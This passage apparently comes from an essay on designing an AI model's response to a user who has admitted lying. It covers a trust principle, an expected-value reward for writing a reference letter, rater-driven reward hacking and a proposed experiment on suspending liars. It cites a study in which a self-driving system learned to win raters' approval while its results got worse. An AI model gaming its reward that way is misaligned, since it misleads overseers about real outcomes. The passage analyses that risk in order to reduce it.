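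A reasonable principle would be that when a user has lied, the assistant should be more careful with requests that depend on trusting that user, keep helping with everything else, and not hold the lie against other users. The last part matters if several people from one firm use the assistant, because Chen found that models can apply what they have learned about a group to members they have not encountered.

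Finally, the developer needs a reward. Neither of the moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues used fits this case. The duty-based penalty doesn't cover how to treat someone who has just cheated, and the sum of both players' payoffs leaves out the managers. Suppose instead that a second reference is worth 4 if the man's story is true and does 10 units of harm to others if it is false. If q is the chance that it is true, writing the letter is worth

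4q − 10(1 − q).

Before he admitted the lie, the assistant might have put q at 95%, making the letter worth 3.3. If q is now 60%, the letter is worth −1.6, so the assistant should ask the manager to confirm before writing it. Helping with the driving test is worth as much as before, so the two requests are valued differently even though the reward has no term for punishment.

Human raters may prefer a more dramatic answer. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, raters rewarded apparent heroism over good outcomes, and the system learned to earn their approval while its results got worse. Raters here might reward the assistant for a stern speech to the liar. The developer can reduce this risk by telling raters what happens to the managers and by scoring what the assistant does separately from its tone. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which adjusted models' internal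 activity to make them more forgiving, found that an AI judge's ratings of forgiveness did not always match the models' choices.

The developer might still consider adding a penalty for liars, such as a day without access. Evidence that punishment deters cheating would change the choice, but only if it came from people in a similar position. Players in a public goods game can't leave and come back under another name, whereas the man can open a new account in a minute. The developer could test this by suspending some users who admit to a lie, only warning others, and comparing how often each group lies over the next month, including from new accounts where it can trace them.
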